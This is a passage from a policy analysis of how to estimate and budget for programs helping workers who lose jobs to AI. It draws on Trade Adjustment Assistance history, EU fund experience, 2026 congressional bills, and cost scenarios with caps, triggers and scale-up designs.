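Manski describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. One is to pick the option with the lowest worst-case cost, here the full program, which never costs more than $4 billion. The other is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, here the small program. If probabilities are available, waiting is cheapest on average when the chance of a wave is below 20 percent, and the full program is cheapest when it is above 60 percent. The small program is cheapest in between, so a legislator who puts the chance at 25 percent and one who puts it at 55 percent can vote for the same bill.

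A legislature that treats one forecast as the truth has little reason to choose the small program. Manski points out that anyone who acts as if they know the future will never pay for more information or spread their money among options. Dynan and colleagues, who describe four AI scenarios without assigning probabilities to them, also conclude that policies that work well in different scenarios would be especially valuable. Their paper starts with the scenarios and considers responses to each one. The RAND method would also estimate the cost of every response in every scenario.

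The method can help Congress choose a design, but it does not produce a budget figure, so CBO would still have to score the bill. It also takes time. CBO needs two weeks on average to prepare an ordinary estimate, according to Brady. Testing several designs over thousands of futures would be realistic only for a few large bills, and probably while their sponsors were still drafting them.

### The surge of 1980

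A range of estimates would have prepared legislators for the 1980 surge in TAA spending only if estimators had considered a collapse in one industry. Income support cost about $150 million to $260 million a year from fiscal 1977 to 1979, and a range based on those years would have been far too low for 1980. The economist Alan Auerbach, whom Manski quotes, wrote that an honest estimate of a tax change could often be twice or half the published one. Applied to 1979 spending, that rule gives a range of $128 million to $512 million, but the government paid $1,622 million in 1980.

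Manski's proposal would still have improved on what Congress received. If Congress had required a high score in 1979, CBO would have had to quantify its warning about rising unemployment. The Senate Finance Committee staff's data on auto petitions would have been the obvious starting point.

A rating would have helped less, because the OBR rates new measures and the surge came in an existing program. For existing programs, it uses other tools, such as alternative scenarios and tests of how spending responds to the economy. The OBR could have rated the proposal to cover suppliers' workers. CBO had called its $100 million estimate for them very rough, so the data would probably have received the worst grade. Legislators would have known that the figure was unreliable, but not that the cost could be several times higher in a year like 1980.

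The RAND method would have exposed the problem if its futures had included one with more than about 330,000 recipients at 1980 payment levels. Analysts have less reason to leave out extreme cases with this method than when they build an interval. An extreme assumption widens a published range and makes the estimate look useless, while adding one future to a test of 64 changes little unless it reveals a weakness.

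### Unspent grants in Europe

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF) has the opposite problem, because governments regularly spend much less than their grants. In the seven most recent finished cases, they spent between 8 and 100 percent of the money, so an interval for a single grant would be very wide. For Finland's request of €410,310, that record gives a range of about €33,000 to €410,000. The request is at the top of the range, so anyone approving the grant would see that it was a maximum and not a forecast.

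The OBR's standard that estimates be central would have exposed this error more directly than its ratings, because an estimate that turns out too high in nearly every case is not central. Staff who compared new requests with old results could have refused to endorse it. The EU's estimates are also easier to correct than Britain's, because their average shortfall has been steady enough for a standard adjustment, which the OBR could not find for tax measures.

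Robust decision making would have been more useful for setting the fund's annual ceiling, though the result depends on whether the EU counts unused money or turning workers away as failure. A high ceiling leaves money unused in most years, while the lower ceiling that the EU adopted in 2024 would turn workers away in a repeat of 2010.

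## Estimating the cost of proposed AI adjustment programs

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 to help workers who might lose jobs to AI. Many of the bills would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The sponsors limit the cost with fixed sums, dedicated taxes or an unemployment threshold.

| Bill | What it would pay for | What limits the cost |
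|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (2025) | Data, forecasts and a study of an adjustment program | About $54 million through 2030 |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act (February 2026) | Training grants | $40 million a year for one set of grants; no fixed sum for others |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act (July 2026) | Training, grants to employers, pilots of wage insurance | Revenue from a tax change, appropriations and a five-year life |
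| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August 2026) | Publicly funded jobs | Revenue from a tax on AI companies |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (September 2026) | A trust fund for workers and communities | Revenue from taxes on technology companies |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (October 2026) | Longer unemployment benefits | 52 weeks only when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent |

No official score of any of these bills appears to be public. CBO is required to score a bill only after a full committee approves it, and PRIA's bill-tracking page *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* lists that bill as introduced, with no cosponsors.

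### Grants, studies and dedicated taxes

The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would authorize $40 million a year for national dislocated worker grants through fiscal 2030, according to Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes bills. At $13,062 per trainee, the average cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in fiscal 2015, that amount would train about 3,100 people a year.

The PREPARE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give the Department of Labor $1 million to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, including its cost under different designs, and to publish the results within two years. The bill would not pay any benefits. The draft Great American AI Act would order a similar study.

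The PREPARE Act would also make the department forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and the department would later grade it against the outcome and a simple benchmark such as a continued trend. If officials used all the time the bill allows, the first grades would arrive about three and a half years after enactment. The forecasts would exclude recessions unrelated to AI, although a recession helped overwhelm TAA in 1980. They would also cover employment and not layoffs, so estimators would still have to guess how much of any decline would come from unfilled vacancies rather than layoffs.

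The fund that Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced in July would be far larger. Under the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or main cause of their trouble. The Secretary of Labor would use unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends to decide whom to help first. Priority groups include anyone on unemployment benefits and recent graduates facing a weak job market. For some courses, students and workers would pay a third of the cost when they enroll and another third if they drop out. The first payment on a $13,062 course would be about $4,350, which could reduce take-up, much as upfront premiums did for the health credit.

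Warner's bill would raise the money by ending bonus depreciation for AI data centers. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. For five years, the Treasury would estimate the extra revenue from the change and transfer that amount to the fund. Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the department could spend it.

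Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) estimated in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a similar tax change in another Warner bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. This is their central estimate, and the range is $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion. They work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes the change. The other bill exempts buildings with a high environmental rating, and they assumed that 10 percent of the data centers would qualify. Without the exemption, the central estimate would be about $33 billion.

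Nearly all of this revenue, $29.7 billion, arrives by 2031, and from 2034 the change reduces revenue, because it mostly makes companies pay taxes earlier. If a company buys $100 million of equipment and has to deduct $20 million a year for five years instead of deducting it all at once, then at a 21 percent tax rate it pays $16.8 million more in the first year and $4.2 million less in each of the next four, so the total is the same.

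The fund would receive the early gains, and the rest of the budget would bear the losses after the transfers stopped. A ten-year score would count most of those losses, so the tax change would probably offset much less of the fund's spending than its first five years suggest.

Revenue would also depend on data center construction, not layoffs. The central estimate falls from $6.9 billion in 2027 to $3.7 billion in 2031, when job losses could be growing. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on AI companies' sales that would avoid this mismatch. Its rate would rise with unemployment so that a public jobs program could grow when more people needed work. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also tax technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and would put the money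 into a federal trust fund, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Instead of creating a fund, Senator Ron Wyden's bill would lengthen unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent. The standard maximum is now 26 weeks (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). At the average benefit that CBO projects for 2026, paying all 26 extra weeks to a million people would cost about $12 billion.

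### An open entitlement modeled on TAA

None of these bills shows the cost of guaranteeing help to everyone who loses a job to AI, but the cost equation can give a rough estimate. Suppose Congress created a program for these workers on TAA's terms, with paid training and income support after state benefits run out, but with no cap on either.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced by AI each year | 155,000 | 2 million | 5.4 million |
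| Share who claim | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Cost per claimant | $9,400 | $22,500 | $35,200 |
| Cost per year | $0.2 billion | $11.3 billion | $95 billion |

The columns are illustrations, and the middle one is not a forecast. The low number of workers is a yearly rate based on the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January through November 2026, as counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The middle number comes from the third scenario of Dynan and colleagues, which implies between 1 million and 3 million job losses a year, depending on how long people stay out of work. The high number is based on unemployment rising from 4 to 20 percent in five years, the worst outcome that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested, with none of the additional unemployed finding work in that time.

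Other published views fall within this range. Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America* cites a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030, which would be 3 million a year over the four years from 2027, though people can change occupations without being laid off. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), experts thought AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment, which would put the number nearer the low end.

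The 16 and 25 percent take-up rates come from TAA in the early 2000s, while the 50 percent rate is an assumption. If AI made new jobs harder to find, more people would use up their state benefits and then claim the program's benefits.

TAA's payments in 1999 imply about 20 weeks of basic income support per recipient. At the average weekly unemployment benefit of $471 that CBO projects for 2026, this would cost $9,400 per claimant. Adding a course at the 2015 price raises the cost to $22,500. The high estimate assumes that everyone trains for as long as the average worker who left TAA in 2015, and so receives 47 weeks of income support. None of the three estimates includes administration or any rise in training prices since 2015.

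The high estimate is about 400 times the low one. Changing one input at a time and holding the other two at their middle values shows where the spread comes from:

| Input changed | Cost per year, from its low value to its high value |
|---|---|
| Workers displaced by AI | $0.9 billion to $30.4 billion |
| Share who claim | $7.2 billion to $22.5 billion |
| Cost per claimant | $4.7 billion to $17.6 billion |

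The number of displaced workers varies by a factor of 35, while take-up and training costs together vary by a factor of 12. Better data on either of the latter would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. All three inputs would also tend to rise together in a large wave of layoffs, which makes the two extremes more plausible than if the errors were independent.

The estimate assumes that officials certify everyone who loses a job to AI. TAA's approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to 12 percent in 1982. For the same number of lost jobs, the middle estimate would fall to $9.1 billion at the 1980 rate and $1.4 billion at the 1982 rate.

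The estimate also leaves out regular unemployment benefits. In the high case, 2.7 million people would draw about $33 billion in these benefits before they qualified for the new program. A budget score would exclude this money because current law already provides it, but the government would still have to pay it.

This calculation works poorly for permanent job loss. In the most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, about 10 million fewer people are working after 30 years. If none of them returned to work, that would be only about 340,000 job losses a year, fewer than in the milder third scenario. A program that supports each person for a year or two would look cheap in that scenario, even though most of the people it helped would still be out of work when the payments ended.

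### The same program with a cap, a trigger or no cause test

Three changes to the design give very different totals. The first caps spending at $6 billion a year, about what Warner's tax change might raise on average during its first five years. The second opens the program only when national unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, the figure in Wyden's bill. The third removes the cause test, which adds the 6.0 million people CBO expects to start unemployment benefits in 2026 to those displaced by AI.

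| Design | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entitlement, AI job losses only | $0.2 billion | $11.3 billion | $95 billion |
| With a $6 billion cap | $0.2 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| With a trigger at 8.5 percent unemployment | $0 | $0 | $95 billion |
| Open to all displaced workers | $9.3 billion | $45 billion | $201 billion |

Under the open entitlement, taxpayers first cover any spending above the forecast. Workers may bear the cost later, as they did in 1981, when Congress responded to TAA's surge by cutting benefits for people who had not yet claimed. Officials applying the cause test may also wrongly reject petitions, an error that does not appear as an overrun because the program pays those workers nothing. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) argues that TAA failed to reach many of the people it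 was meant for. A new program that did the same could come in under budget.

A $6 billion cap would limit spending, but if the forecast were too low, some applicants would go without help. In the middle case, the money would cover about 267,000 of the 500,000 people who claim. In the high case, it would cover only about 170,000 of 2.7 million, because each person would need help for longer. The program would help fewer people in the worse labor market, though its accounts would show the same $6 billion in both cases. People who lost jobs late in the year, or whose states were slow to enroll them, would be the most likely to miss out.

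In the low and middle cases, unemployment would stay well below the 8.5 percent trigger unless a recession came, so up to 2 million people a year would lose jobs to AI and get nothing from the program. In the high case, unemployment would rise steadily from 4 to 20 percent over five years and take about 17 months to reach the trigger, by which time some 7.6 million people would have lost their jobs. An ordinary recession could also open the program, at taxpayers' expense, when AI had displaced few people. An expected-value score would depend almost entirely on the estimated chance of the high case. A 1 percent chance a year gives an expected cost of about $1 billion a year, and a 10 percent chance gives $9.5 billion.

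Removing the cause test cuts the ratio of the high estimate to the low one from 400 to 22, because ordinary layoffs make up most of the claimants in the low and middle cases. The number of displaced workers then varies by less than a factor of two and is the smallest source of uncertainty. Take-up and the cost per claimant add more, and both depend heavily on rules that Congress writes. But removing the test also widens the range in dollars, and at the middle values the program would cost taxpayers about $34 billion a year even if AI displaced nobody.

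The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors this approach and calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, though much of the money would then go to people AI had not affected.

Warner's bill does not test what caused a worker's job loss, but it limits spending, so its budget would be predictable and each worker would get little help. Spreading $6 billion over the 6.0 million people who start unemployment benefits each year would give each person $1,000. Officials would have to choose among the priority groups, and workers would find it hard to know in advance whether they would get anything.

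### Starting small and scaling up

A small program could help the government prepare for large job losses without paying for them in advance. GovAI recommends policies that Congress can adjust and scale as AI's effects become clearer, and Dynan and colleagues suggest a limited, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). With a budget equal to TAA's $790 million appropriation in fiscal 2019, the program could support about 35,000 people a year at the middle cost per claimant.

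If large job losses never came, ten years of this program would cost about $7.9 billion. Ordinary displaced workers could use the places in the meantime, so not all of that would be wasted. The evidence that wage insurance for older workers paid for itself suggests that the government might recover some of the money. A program that only maintained its staff and computer systems would cost much less. The Internal Revenue Service spent about $27 million a year running the health credit for displaced workers, and most of that did not depend on how many people claimed it.

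It is less certain whether a small program could grow fast enough. It would have to expand 14-fold to reach the 500,000 claimants in the middle case and 77-fold to reach the 2.7 million in the high case. The number of TAA recipients increased fourfold in fiscal 1980, and even before that the program was taking more than a year to deliver a typical first payment. Cash benefits, which states already pay through their unemployment systems, would be easier to expand than training, which needs teachers and classrooms.

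Legislators could write the expansion into the law with automatic triggers that increase support when layoffs spike, as Third Way proposes for unemployment benefits. That would raise the official cost estimate. If the high case had a 5 percent chance of occurring in any year, the expected cost of the small program and its expansion would be about $5.5 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion for the small program alone. Sponsors who need to stay within a budget target therefore have a reason to leave the expansion to a later vote, but workers would get the added support late if that vote were delayed, and not at all if it failed.

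The kind of help may have to change as well as the amount. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance if AI causes only short spells of unemployment, and an income guarantee if unemployment becomes widespread and lasting. A guarantee equal to the average unemployment benefit would cost about $245 billion a year for the 10 million people left without work in the most severe scenario, more than any design in the comparison. Running a small training program would give administrators little practice for running an income guarantee.

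A small program could also end before it was needed. Warner's fund would expire five years after enactment, and the Labor Department's report on whether to extend it would be due between the fourth and fifth years. If the department took all the time allowed, Congress would receive the report as the fund expired.
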